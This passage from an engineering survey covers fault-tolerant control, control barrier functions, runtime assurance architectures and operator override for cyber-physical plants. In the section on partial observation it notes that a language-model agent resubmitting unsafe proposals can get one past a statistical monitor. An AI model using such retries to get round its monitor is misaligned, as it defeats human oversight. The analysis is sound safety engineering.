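(∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)Lⱼu) ≥ −α(h(x)).

An entry of 0.5 would represent the half-strength brakes. The controller looks for one command that satisfies the condition for every failure pattern j on the list, so it does not have to work out which actuator has failed. Such a command exists only if the remaining actuators can still control the plant and the conditions do not conflict. To check for conflicts in advance, the method expresses a conflict as a set of polynomial equations and inequalities, then searches for an algebraic proof that no state satisfies them all.

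The method was tested on a simulated Boeing 747 with three rudder actuators, which had to keep its rate of turn within a narrow band. One actuator failed after 2.5 seconds and recovered at five seconds, just as another failed. The fault-tolerant controller kept the aircraft within the band. A comparison controller, which diagnosed the failure before adjusting its commands, let the aircraft leave the band when the first actuator failed. At least two actuators were always working, so the test did not cover a compound fault.

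### When the sensors disagree

Sensor faults need a different approach, because a false reading distorts the controller's estimate of the plant's state. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Clark, Li and Zhang, 2020) proposes running several state estimators side by side. Each estimator ignores the sensors that one fault would corrupt, so if a listed fault occurs, at least one estimator uses only good readings. Each estimate produces a barrier condition, and the controller tries to satisfy them all.

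As with the robot in the corridor, a bad sensor can push the estimates so far apart that no command satisfies every condition. The later version of the method by Zhang, Li and Clark therefore adds an estimator for each pair of faults that ignores the sensors either fault affects. If two estimates disagree by more than a threshold, the controller compares both with the estimate for the pair and drops any that is too far from it. If the conditions still conflict, it repeatedly drops the estimate that fits its own readings worst until a command satisfies all the remaining conditions.

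Eighteen possible sensor faults would need 18 estimators, plus 153 for the pairs. The pair estimators only help to find a single fault. They do not make the plant safe when two faults occur together, because the safety proof assumes that only one pattern from the list occurs at a time. The proof covers a joint fault only if the analyst lists it as a separate pattern. Zhang, Li and Clark's example is an attacker who deceives a vehicle's satellite navigation and laser scanner at the same time. Their guarantee is also a probability over a limited period, and the proven lower bound falls exponentially as the period gets longer.

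Covering every joint fault would require much more redundancy. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, require that the plant's state can still be estimated after removing the sensors affected by any two fault patterns. If every pair of sensors is a pattern, two patterns can involve four different sensors, so tolerating faults in any two sensors requires estimating the state with any four removed. The method also has to enumerate combinations of faults, according to *Resilient CPS*, a project page about this line of work.

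The 2024 work also replaces the hand-written h with a neural network. Training penalises envelopes that include unsafe states or states where no command satisfies the barrier conditions, and rewards larger envelopes. In simulations, the resulting controller steered a robot past a pedestrian and kept a spacecraft at a safe distance from its target despite a false position reading. A neural barrier function trained without faults failed in both cases.

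The successful runs are useful evidence that the controller works, but the theorem does not cover them. It requires the training errors to reach zero and the spacing between training samples to shrink towards zero. The spacecraft has six state variables, so its 4,096 samples amount to only four per variable, with one in each cell of side 1. The forbidden zone around the target has a radius of only 0.25, so a region that matters could fall between samples.

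Sensor and actuator faults often occur together, as in the car example. Zhang, Li and Clark handle them with separate schemes and leave attacks on both to future work. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities [Extended Version]* (2025) covers both, but only for plants whose nonlinear behaviour lies between two straight lines. Even for these plants, the original design problem is too hard for standard solvers, so the method uses stricter conditions that are easier to compute.

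### Guarding against any command, or detecting the bad ones

Research on attacks can be used to model operators, because a confused operator, like an attacker, can send commands that the controller did not choose. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) assumes the vulnerable actuators can do anything within their limits, and controls the remaining ones to keep the plant safe regardless. This is a stronger requirement than coping with dead actuators, because a valve moving the wrong way does more harm than one that has stopped.

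It is also a pessimistic model of an operator. In that paper's example, an earlier method of this kind was so conservative that the plant's starting state did not meet its requirements. Adding a detector solved the problem, because the controller no longer had to behave as if an attack were always under way.

Zhang, Li and Clark reached a different conclusion about detection. In their tests, the comparison controllers identified the faults correctly but responded too slowly to prevent a violation. Both results are plausible because the outcome depends on how long detection takes compared with the time available. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres during each second of diagnosis. Someone supervising the acetone plant has minutes to diagnose a fault, and a controller that assumed the worst about every valve for that long would give up a lot of production for no benefit.

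A third option is to accept a temporary violation. The method in *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs for Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Rajabinezhad and Zuo, 2026) needs no advance limit on the size of a false command, only on how fast it grows. The tradeoff is that it guarantees the plant will return to the safe set within a finite time, but not that it will never leave. That may be acceptable for a limit on product purity, but not where a single violation could be catastrophic, such as at the edge of a cliff.

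### Checking a neural network in the loop

The calculations so far let the controller choose the best available command. A trained network may not choose it, so a state in the envelope may still be unsafe with that network in control. To check the network, the analyst substitutes its output N(x) for u and examines the behavior of the combined system, ẋ = f(x, N(x), d).

A barrier certificate can prove that such a system is safe. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use a function B with the opposite sign from h, so that positive values mean danger. It has to meet three conditions:

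1. B is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B equals zero, the plant's motion makes it decrease.

A plant that starts where B is zero or negative would have to cross B = 0 to reach danger, and the third condition prevents this. Zhao and colleagues train the controller and the certificate together, penalizing violations of the conditions at sampled points. A separate program then tries to prove that the conditions hold everywhere. In their running example, a car follows a straight path using a controller with five neurons in its hidden layer and a certificate with ten.

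The certificate applies only to the equations that the program checked. If the steering loses half its effect, the first two conditions still hold, but the third may fail because it involves the plant's motion. An analyst has to check the third condition again for each fault and each human command, or find one certificate that holds for all of them.

The main alternative is to compute all the states the plant could reach from a given set of starting states. Zhao and colleagues caution that this usually proves safety only for a limited time, and that the error in the computed set can grow very quickly. But the method suits faults with a known range of severity, because the analyst can treat severity as part of the starting state. For the car, ten ranges of speed, ten of distance, five of braking strength and five of sensor error would give 2,500 sets of starting states to check.

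*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) verifies neural controllers box by box in this way. The verifier is sound but incomplete. Every starting state in a box that passes is safe, but a box may fail either because the controller is unsafe or because the verifier overestimated where the plant could go. Smaller boxes reduce the overestimate but take longer to check.

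They also found that retraining a controller to fix one box can break another that had passed. This is a particular danger for compound faults, because retraining a network to handle weak brakes and a bad sensor could make normal driving worse. Their method protects the boxes that have already passed. It repaired 81.4% of the failing region for a simulated underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

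### A pilot who may decide to go around

An operator's decision can also change the plant's whole mode of operation. In 2002, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues studied a large airliner landing on autopilot in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*. The pilot may abandon the landing at any moment before touchdown, and they asked whether the cockpit display gives the pilot enough information to make that decision safely. The automation in this study is conventional rather than learned.

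The model is "hybrid" because it combines continuous motion with discrete modes. In the flare, just before touchdown, the flaps are set to 30 degrees and the engines are idling. If the pilot starts a go-around, the flaps move to 20 degrees and the engines go to full thrust. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot raises the landing gear. Each mode has its own equations and its own limits on speed, angle of climb or descent, and angle of attack.

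The permitted speed is 55.57 to 87.46 m/s in the flare and 63.79 to 97.74 m/s in the go-around. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s is within its limits for landing, but it is almost 4 m/s too slow as soon as the pilot starts a go-around. This can happen without any fault on the aircraft, and when the pilot has a good reason to go around, such as a vehicle on the runway.

Oishi and colleagues computed one envelope for landing and another for going around. From any state in the overlap, the aircraft can do either safely. Within each group of automatic modes, the computed control law keeps the aircraft inside the envelope, so only a mode switch controlled by the pilot can take it outside.

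An overlap works here, although it failed for the car, because the pilot chooses one manoeuvre or the other and the aircraft never has to survive both at once. But the overlap guarantees a safe choice only at the moment the pilot chooses. To keep the go-around available until touchdown, the whole landing path would have to stay inside the overlap.

The next step was to compare the aircraft with its display. They divided each mode into nine regions, according to whether the aircraft is inside, on the edge of, or outside each of the two envelopes. They then stepped through the aircraft's modes and the display's modes together, looking for three kinds of mismatch:

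- The same event takes the aircraft and the display to states of different types, such as an unsafe state and a normal climb.
- The aircraft makes a change that the display does not show.
- The display shows a change that the aircraft cannot make.

Pressing the go-around switch is unsafe at 60 m/s but may be safe at 70 m/s, and a display that shows only the current mode does not show which case applies. The envelope calculation therefore also identifies what information the pilot needs to see.

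Sometimes the pilot and the automation act on the same controls at the same time. In *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, Matni and Oishi consider a pilot who can "fight" the autopilot this way. They compute the regions where this conflict can occur and divide the aircraft's states into several levels of safety.

The landing study includes a human decision and the Boeing 747 test includes equipment faults, but neither includes both. In principle, an analyst could combine the two approaches by creating a separate version of each flight mode for each set of faults. The analyst would compute the two-fault envelopes first. Each single-fault envelope would then have to stay inside every two-fault envelope that could suddenly apply, and the fault-free envelopes would have to stay inside the single-fault ones. With four flight modes and 18 possible faults,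 there would be 4 × (1 + 18 + 153) = 688 versions to compute.

### A second fault before the controller has adapted

Controllers that keep adapting during operation usually come with a different kind of proof, that their errors stay bounded. These proofs often assume that a fault changes the plant once and then stays constant until the next event.

Let e be the difference between the plant's behaviour and the desired behaviour. Let θ* be an unknown property of the plant, such as the effectiveness of a rudder, and θ̂ the controller's estimate of it. The error follows ė = −ke + (θ̂ − θ*)φ, where k is a positive constant and φ is a signal that the controller can measure. The controller changes θ̂ at the rate −γeφ, where γ is the learning rate. The proof combines both errors in a single quantity,

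V = ½e² + (θ̂ − θ*)²/(2γ),

which changes at the rate

V̇ = −ke² − (θ̂ − θ*)θ̇*/γ.

If θ* is constant, the last term disappears and V can never increase. Since ½e² is part of V, the error e can never exceed √(2V). If θ* keeps changing, as it would with a growing leak, the last term can be positive and this argument no longer works.

A sudden fault makes θ* jump, and V jumps with it. Suppose γ = 4, the controller has adapted perfectly, and a fault changes θ* by 1. V rises to 1/8, so the error cannot exceed 0.5. A second fault of the same size and direction, arriving after the controller has adapted to the first, gives the same bound. If it arrives before θ̂ has moved, the estimate is wrong by 2, V rises to 1/2, and the bound on the error doubles to 1. If the safety limit is 0.8, the proof guarantees safety after each fault alone but not after both in quick succession, although the actual error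 might still stay below 0.8.

More time between faults does not always help. The error e can settle to zero while θ̂ is still wrong, because the controller learns only when φ contains enough information. An aircraft in steady flight hardly moves its rudder, so the controller learns little about how well the rudder works. Emami and colleagues note that neural flight controllers can train poorly when their signals vary too little. The remaining error in θ̂ is a latent fault that another fault or a sharp manoeuvre can expose.

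A higher learning rate reduces the calculated bound, but the equations above do not include the actuator limits that fast learning can reach. Human actions can also restart the process. When a pilot moves the flaps, for example, the aircraft's response changes, so θ* jumps as it would after a fault.

### What the calculation costs

Reachability calculations quickly become impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion, which would take eight terabytes to store at eight bytes each. Bayen and colleagues wrote in 2007 that better algorithms and computers had raised the limit from two variables to four or five. Computers have improved since then, but each added variable still multiplies the work by 100. A distillation column with 30 trays has at least 30 variables if the model tracks the composition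 on each tray, and a clock to model a delayed operator adds another.

Analysts often simplify the model to make the calculation possible, which introduces errors. In their main landing model, Bayen and colleagues let the pilot set the angle of attack directly, because a more realistic version needed more computing power than they had. They stress that the proof applies to the mathematical model. Engineers can add a margin for model error, but compound faults require a larger one. If the car's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, the normal stopping distance grows by 5.6 metres, and the distance with all three problems grows by 13.4 metres.

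The car also shows how wide bounds on an operator's actions can leave the envelope empty. Suppose the driver can accelerate for as long as they like and the car's response is the sum of the two commands. If the driver adds 2 m/s² and the damaged brakes remove 2 m/s², the car never slows down, so no distance is enough to stop in. An empty envelope may mean that the plant is dangerous or that the analyst has allowed combinations that cannot happen. The calculation alone cannot show which, so the analyst has to check the evidence about faults and operators.

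If the combinations are realistic, the designer can use the same calculation to compare remedies. For the car with all three problems, correcting the sensor reduces the required distance reading from 183 metres to 163. Limiting the driver's override to one second reduces it to about 151, and a backup that preserves full braking reduces it to 122.5. None of these alone makes the original 110-metre margin sufficient, but slowing the car to 13.6 m/s does.

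## Enforcing the envelope during operation

A computed envelope protects a plant only if something in the control loop enforces it. Runtime assurance does this by monitoring an untrusted controller and replacing or altering its commands when they would take the plant too close to the envelope's edge. Its main advantage is that the proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and a simpler fallback controller, not the learned controller.

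### One control cycle

The car from the previous section needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s with healthy brakes. We assume its control loop runs ten times a second.

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor estimates the car's distance from the edge and its speed, then predicts both for the next cycle as if the command had taken effect.
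3. A decision rule compares the prediction with the envelope. At 60 metres from the edge, the car would be at 58 metres next, so the rule accepts the command. At 51 metres it would be at 49, so the rule rejects it.
4. An accepted command goes to the actuators. After a rejection the fallback controller brakes fully instead, and the car stops a metre from the edge.

A monitor enforces only the limits written into it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, into simulated drives. A monitor that checked only driving safety left the mission success rate at 0.44, the same as no monitor, because most of these commands could be carried out safely. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its journey raised the rate to 0.73 over 108 runs. The planner in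 those runs followed hand-written rules, and a trained network supplied the commands only in a small pilot.

### Simplex and its descendants

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and co-workers. Simplex pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller. The baseline has a recoverable region, the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. It takes over if the high-performance controller proposes a command that would move the plant out of this region within one time step.

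The recoverable region is the baseline's own envelope, so a baseline that can only brake has a smaller region than one that can also steer.

In the traditional design, once the baseline takes over, it stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a method for returning control to the neural network. While the baseline runs the plant, the network keeps generating commands, which are not executed. A program simulates the effect of each command and retrains the network, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region. The network regains control once a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch within a set number of steps, or once the plant is far enough from the switching boundary.

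Phan and colleagues trained networks for a million time steps to balance a simulated pendulum, then tested them from 1,000 starting states. One training method replaced each unrecoverable command with the baseline's command and taught the network from the replacement. Networks trained this way produced an unrecoverable command in every test run, while networks penalized for their own bad commands produced none. A network that trains behind a safety layer can therefore come to depend on it, because it never learns the consequences of its own mistakes.

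Retraining during an emergency relies on examples from a model of the plant, which the fault may have made wrong. The pendulum test did not cover this weakness. If a car's brakes have lost half their force but the model still has them at full strength, the network learns to control a car with stronger brakes than the real one. The simulation used to decide when to hand back control has the same error.

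### Looking ahead to the wrong boundary

A popular alternative is to simulate the learned controller for the next few seconds and switch only if the plant would become unsafe, but *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule does not guarantee safety. With a two-second look-ahead, a car holding 20 m/s looks safe until it is 40 metres from the edge, but it needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor has to check whether the car will leave the recoverable region, which happens before it goes over the edge.

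Switching at the boundary of the recoverable region is safe but can interrupt the learned controller when it would have turned back on its own. Miller and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to find the switching rule, and in most of their simulated aircraft and vehicle scenarios the resulting rule kept the untrusted controller in charge for significantly longer.

Designers also have to choose when to compute the region. Computing it in advance saves time during operation, but the region is then small because it has to allow for every situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does most of the computation in advance and fits the region to current conditions during operation. The fitting took 0.0281 milliseconds on average in a 50-millisecond control period. In three runs of one configuration, the safer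 controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds.

### Altering a command instead of rejecting it

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the learned controller's command that satisfies the barrier condition from the previous section. If the controller proposes u_L, the filter sends the command u that minimises (u − u_L)² subject to that condition. For the car at 60 metres, the condition required braking of at least 3 m/s². If the controller proposes braking at 1 m/s², the filter raises it to 3 m/s². It leaves a proposal of 3.5 m/s² unchanged. A Simplex switch would do nothing until the car was almost at 50 metres, then brake fully.

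| Architecture | When it intervenes | What it does | Who controls the plant next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | The next state would leave the recoverable region | Baseline replaces the learned controller | The baseline, for good |
| Neural Simplex | The same | The same, while the network retrains | The network, after a simulated check |
| Look-ahead switching | A predicted state would leave the chosen region | Fallback replaces the learned controller | Whichever controller the next prediction allows |
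| Safety filter | The command breaks the barrier condition | Makes the smallest sufficient change | The learned controller, with altered commands |

The filter's smoothness is an advantage when a person is on board, but it can also hide problems. Someone who sees the car slowing gently may not know that the learned controller commanded a different action, or that the filter is already using most of the available braking.

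### What the aviation standard asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) contains the most detailed published requirements. It mainly covers uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to crewed ones. A learned controller would be what the standard calls a "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. Four kinds of trusted component surround it: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions that can keep the aircraft safe, and a switch that passes on exactly one command at a time.

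Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the standard was in draft, explain that these components need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If losing flight control would be catastrophic, the monitor has to meet the strictest requirements even though the network does not.

The standard sets an outer limit, which the aircraft must never cross, and an inner threshold at which recovery starts. The designer must measure every delay from sensor reading to completed recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches to a recovery function, and detect failures in the trusted components. Recovery functions may use only data that the input manager has checked, and their output must be ready when the monitor selects them. ASTM also recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and a design that does not switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. It warns designers against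 using the architecture to make up for a poor complex function.

The standard defines coverage as

D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

where each D_R contains the operating points at which one recovery function works, and each D_M those at which one monitor works. Every point needs at least one of each, and the designer must keep the aircraft inside D. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a gap calls for a new monitor or recovery function, or a ban on operating there. The standard counts all reachable points, "nominal, or otherwise", so states with faults belong in the calculation too. This makes it demanding for compound faults, because a designer can forbid a speed or an altitude but can't forbid a second fault.

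### Enough time to hand over

A correct monitor is useless if the fallback starts too late. Let T(x) be the shortest time in which the plant could leave the fallback's recoverable region from state x, given the worst that the learned controller, the listed faults and the operators could do. The monitor then has to trigger while

t_sample + t_detect + t_decide + t_act < T(x).

The terms are the wait for the next sensor reading, the time to detect the problem, the time to decide and switch, and the time before the actuators respond. Suppose these take 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 seconds in the car, a total of 0.8 seconds. If the learned controller accelerates at 1 m/s² during that time, the car covers 16.3 metres, reaches 20.8 m/s, and then needs 54.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to trigger at a distance of at least 70.4 metres. At 75 metres T(x) is about 0.98 seconds, which is enough,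 but at 70 metres it is 0.78 seconds and the handover comes too late.

A fault can also shrink the recoverable region immediately. If the brakes are down to half strength, the monitor has to trigger braking 124.5 metres from the edge. If it still uses the 70.4-metre trigger and the weakness shows up only when the car brakes, the car will go over the edge at almost 15 m/s. Detecting a dangerous command faster would not help much, because the extra 54 metres are needed to stop with weaker brakes. The designer has to allow for weak brakes in advance or test them often enough to find the fault before they are needed.

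Proofs often simplify these delays. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives a rule that starts the fallback when the remaining safe time is one sampling period or less. It assumes that switching is instantaneous and that an earlier check has shown the fallback to be safe from every state where the switch can happen. If the rule were applied to the car unchanged, it could trigger with 0.1 seconds left, although detection, decision and braking need another 0.7 seconds.

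Worst-case computation times matter more than averages here. The adaptive region calculation that averaged 0.0281 milliseconds once took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times as long. That is still well within a 50-millisecond period, but the measurement was preliminary and the cause of the spike needs further investigation. Gao and colleagues point out that learned policies can also take a variable time to compute a command. A robot can hide the delay by computing a longer series of commands at once, but it will then respond more slowly when the scene changes.

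ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, so the person's response time counts toward the same total. When the acetone plant's reflux pump stops, for example, the operator has to respond within the roughly five minutes left after the software confirms the fault.

### Faults that reach the safety layer

Runtime assurance works best when only the learned controller has gone wrong. A compound fault may also involve the monitor, the fallback or the operator.

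The monitor and the controller often read the same sensor. If the car's distance sensor overstates by 20 metres, the 70.4-metre trigger comes when the car is 50.4 metres from the edge, and the car goes over at about 12.6 m/s. ASTM requires the input manager to check that values are plausible and consistent with one another. A compass reading of 400 degrees fails the plausibility check, but a believable distance that is 20 metres wrong will pass unless an independent source contradicts it. Using separate sensors does not always make the monitor independent of the controller. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of shared failures in systems where one learned model both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions. If the monitor uses the controller's learned model of the world, both may miss the same obstacle.

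The fault may also disable the actuator that the fallback needs, as when the acetone plant's vent sticks. A second recovery function that works through different equipment, such as one that cuts the column's heat, would still be available. To detect that the vent has not moved, the monitor should check the measured position or flow instead of the command, which is what the light at Three Mile Island showed.

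A switch between controllers can surprise the crew even when it works perfectly. ASTM's rule against harmful transients concerns the output, but even when the output is smooth, a pilot may not understand why the aircraft has changed course. The evidence comes from conventional automation, including the 737 MAX and the simulator study in which some drivers needed almost 26 seconds to take over. A display should therefore show which controller is active, why the switch occurred, and what would return control to the other controller. A trial with a crew should continue for at least half a minute after the switch, because the crew may create a hazard by trying to undo it.

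A person can also override the safety layer directly. In a car, whether the driver or the safety filter has final authority depends on which acts last. If the accelerator input is applied after the filter, the driver can override even a correct braking command. If it is applied before, the filter limits the driver's input as it would any other untrusted controller's.

### When no monitor can tell

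Two papers from September and October 2026 examine what a monitor can guarantee when its measurements do not reveal the plant's true state. Their results apply to both learned and human-built controllers because they do not depend on how the controller chooses its commands.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when a safety argument can ignore the controller. They assume that the controller cannot bypass the monitor and that engineers have already certified the fallback. Under these assumptions, the monitor must approve a whole set of commands that contains no unsafe ones. Checking proposals one at a time with a statistical test is less safe than the test's error rate suggests. If the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, a controller that keeps submitting new unsafe proposals has a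 40% chance of getting one through within ten attempts and a 92% chance within fifty. This matters for language-model agents and other planners that try again after a rejection.

If the monitor does approve sound sets, the total probability of a violation is at most

Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimated range, each ε is the probability of an error in one cycle's check, and η is the probability that the certified design fails. A deterministic check makes every ε zero. The sum has no term for the controller, so engineers could retrain or replace it without repeating the safety argument. The certificate used to obtain η still has to cover compound faults.

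Their other theorem gives the price of ambiguity. Suppose a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the probability of approving it in the unsafe state, β the probability of refusing it in the safe state, and δ a measure of how differently the two states appear in the readings, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.3 and a limit of 1% on unsafe approvals, any monitor must refuse the safe command at least 69% of the time. If the readings are identical, this minimum rises to 99%.

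Wan and colleagues list three ways to operate safely anyway. Designers can show in advance that the plant never reaches the ambiguous unsafe state, the monitor can approve only commands that are safe in both states, or the fallback can take over. In the acetone plant, for example, if cutting the heat is safe whether the vent is restricted or the pressure gauge is faulty, the monitor can allow it without knowing which fault is present. The paper is a draft with a worked example and no experiments, but the inequality has a short proof and doesn't depend on a particular model of the plant.

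*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers an attacker who can arbitrarily change the readings from a fixed group of up to q measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller. The paper assumes a linear plant, noiseless sensors and a fallback that reacts without delay. Under these assumptions, a monitor that interrupts only after the plant has actually crossed the monitor's trigger can guarantee safety if and only if the state can still be recovered from the readings after removing any 2q channels. The "only if" direction also requires that the controller can push the plant into the state that the attack conceals.

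Distance sensors on a car illustrate the factor of two. If one of two sensors gives a false reading and they read 60 and 120 metres, either could be right, so the monitor cannot determine from them whether the car has passed a 70.4-metre trigger. With three sensors, the monitor can use the two that agree and disregard the third.

The monitor may need less than this, because it only has to determine which side of the safety limit the plant is on. Al-Eryani tested the idea on a simulated mobile-phone network with six cells, where the danger is overload. The network could tolerate one corrupted channel if the limit applied to every cell, two if it applied to one cell, and three if it applied to the total load. Adding trusted counters that no phone could influence helped more. With three of them, the monitor would still work even if all six phone-derived channels were false.

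In another test, an attack corrupted more channels than the network could tolerate, and five monitors tried to keep the load below 1.

| How the monitor uses the readings | Highest load reached | When the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a possible state that the attacker selects | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Refuses to rely on an ambiguous estimate | 0.23 | Step 5 |
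| Acts if any possible state has passed the trigger | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| Does the same with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

Three monitors kept the network safe, so a plant can stay safe even when its state is ambiguous. However, the fallback may interrupt a plant that was operating safely, and the attacker can force this whenever the plant can be pushed as far as the trigger. The last row again shows the importance of the timing condition. Its monitor decided cautiously, but about a state that had already passed, and the load crossed its limit two steps before the fallback took over.

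These figures come from one small simulated network, studied by a single author at a private company. They also concern deliberate attacks, whereas accidental faults are not designed to stay hidden. Even a deliberate attack became detectable in 92% of trials when the attacker's model of the network was wrong by 1%. The theorem is therefore pessimistic for most accidental sensor faults. It is more relevant to common-cause faults, where one bad power supply or software update can make several sensors report the same wrong value and outvote the good one.

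### Who has the last word

The argument for letting operators override a safety filter is that the filter protects only against what its designers included in the model. On the flight before Lion Air 610, the crew could switch off the electric trim and fly by hand. An automatic system that always had priority over the crew would have kept acting on the false angle-of-attack reading. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) uses the 737 MAX accidents as its example of fixed authority combined with faulty sensor data. Its filter regulates how much the automation adds to the operator's workload and always permits the automation to disengage, which guarantees that the filter can find an allowed action. However, disengaging is safe only if the operator can then manage without the automation.

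Supporters of automatic priority can point to cases where a person cannot respond, or cannot respond soon enough. ASTM illustrates its standard with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16s. In this example the pilot is the unassured function, which reverses the usual roles. A licence is evidence of a pilot's competence, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. The system intervenes only when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and hands back control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. Waiting for the pilot's permission could defeat the system's purpose, because an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 metres of height every second, or 500 metres if the pilot takes five seconds to recognise the danger.

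The disagreement is partly about how often each kind of error happens. In an invented example, the filter is wrong in 2% of emergencies and the crew notices and corrects half of those errors, so override rescues 1% of emergencies. If crews also override a correct filter in 3% of emergencies, with fatal results, override does more harm than good. If an independent instrument cuts those wrongful overrides to 0.5%, override does more good than harm. A designer would need to measure the real rates. The Halden crews' failures with the false valve indicator suggest that the independent instrument matters a great deal.

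Compound faults make both the filter and the crew more likely to err, because they take the plant outside the filter's model and confuse the crew. Accidents of only one kind therefore cannot settle whether to trust the filter or the crew.

Part of the objection to automatic priority is that abrupt interventions take away people's sense of control. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested a gentler filter with drivers in a motor-racing task. The filter changes the driver's inputs smoothly and as little as possible, using a safety estimate that a neural network learned by trial and error. Compared with no assistance, it improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' sense of agency or comfort. Compared with a conventional filter, it improved agency, comfort and satisfaction while remaining robust. This is evidence that automatic priority need not take away drivers' sense of control, but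 drivers can also be comfortable with a filter that is acting on data from a faulty sensor.

Authority can be split between the operator and the filter. In the car, the driver could always brake harder than the filter commanded but could not accelerate past its limit. This protects against a filter that overestimates the distance to the edge of the envelope and a driver who presses the wrong pedal. It works because braking is nearly always the safe choice. A chemical plant often has no equivalent action, since opening a vent lowers the pressure but may release flammable vapour.

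Where no direction is reliably safe, time and information are a better basis for choosing between automatic priority and crew override. Automatic priority is easiest to defend when T(x) is shorter than a person's likely response time, when no single sensor can trigger it, and when it ends as soon as the danger has passed. Ground-collision avoidance is designed to meet the first and third conditions. MCAS failed the second and third, because one sensor could trigger it and it kept reactivating. If the crew has minutes to respond and information the filter lacks, override is better, preferably through one deliberate action that fully disconnects the automation.

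### Recovery when the fallback no longer fits

Engineers certify a simple fallback for particular configurations of the plant, and a compound fault can create a configuration they never considered. For example, if weakened brakes can no longer stop a car in time, a fallback that only brakes will fail, but a planner that can also steer might still find a path off the road.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses this kind of recovery for automated driving. When the monitor rejects every normal proposal, a planner looks for a manoeuvre, possibly with several stages, and submits it to a safety check. The car follows an approved manoeuvre while further checks monitor for new hazards or a lack of progress, either of which can trigger braking or a new plan. When the manoeuvre ends, the normal controller regains control if its proposal passes the check. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes cautiously, but this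 braking does not have the same assurance as an approved manoeuvre.

*AutoAgent0* puts sophisticated recovery first and the simple response last. That order makes sense in traffic, where stopping in a live lane can cause a crash. For a plant with a certified fallback, the reverse order is safer. While the fallback can still work, replacing it with a learned recovery means relying on a prediction instead of a proof. Once the plant is outside the fallback's recoverable region, the proof no longer applies, so trying a learned recovery doesn't sacrifice a guarantee.

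It is difficult to detect when damage has defeated the fallback. If the monitor wrongly classifies the brakes as too weak, it may swerve a car that could have stopped. The check on the new manoeuvre also relies on a model that the same damage may have made inaccurate. A recovery policy trained on many kinds of damage could help, provided that its training includes combined faults.

ASTM's rules make it hard to claim safety credit for a learned recovery, because a recovery function has to be assured and the aircraft has to stay within the computed coverage. A designer can still install one for cases beyond that coverage, provided that it cannot start while a certified fallback would work and that the safety case does not rely on it.

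## Searching for dangerous combinations in simulation

Runtime assurance protects a plant against the combinations its designers thought of. Finding the ones they missed takes a different kind of testing, because they can't all be listed. The test programme for the acetone plant left out 720 triples of faults from different groups, and running each with 25 combinations of onset times and six operator responses would take 108,000 runs, or 75 days at a minute per run. An automated search does a small fraction of these runs and uses each result to choose the next.

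A search can find any failing run, find the most probable failing run, or estimate the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines these as separate tasks. The methods are "black-box" because they need only the simulator's inputs and outputs. This suits learned controllers because nobody has to read the controller's rule.

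### Putting a fault into the loop

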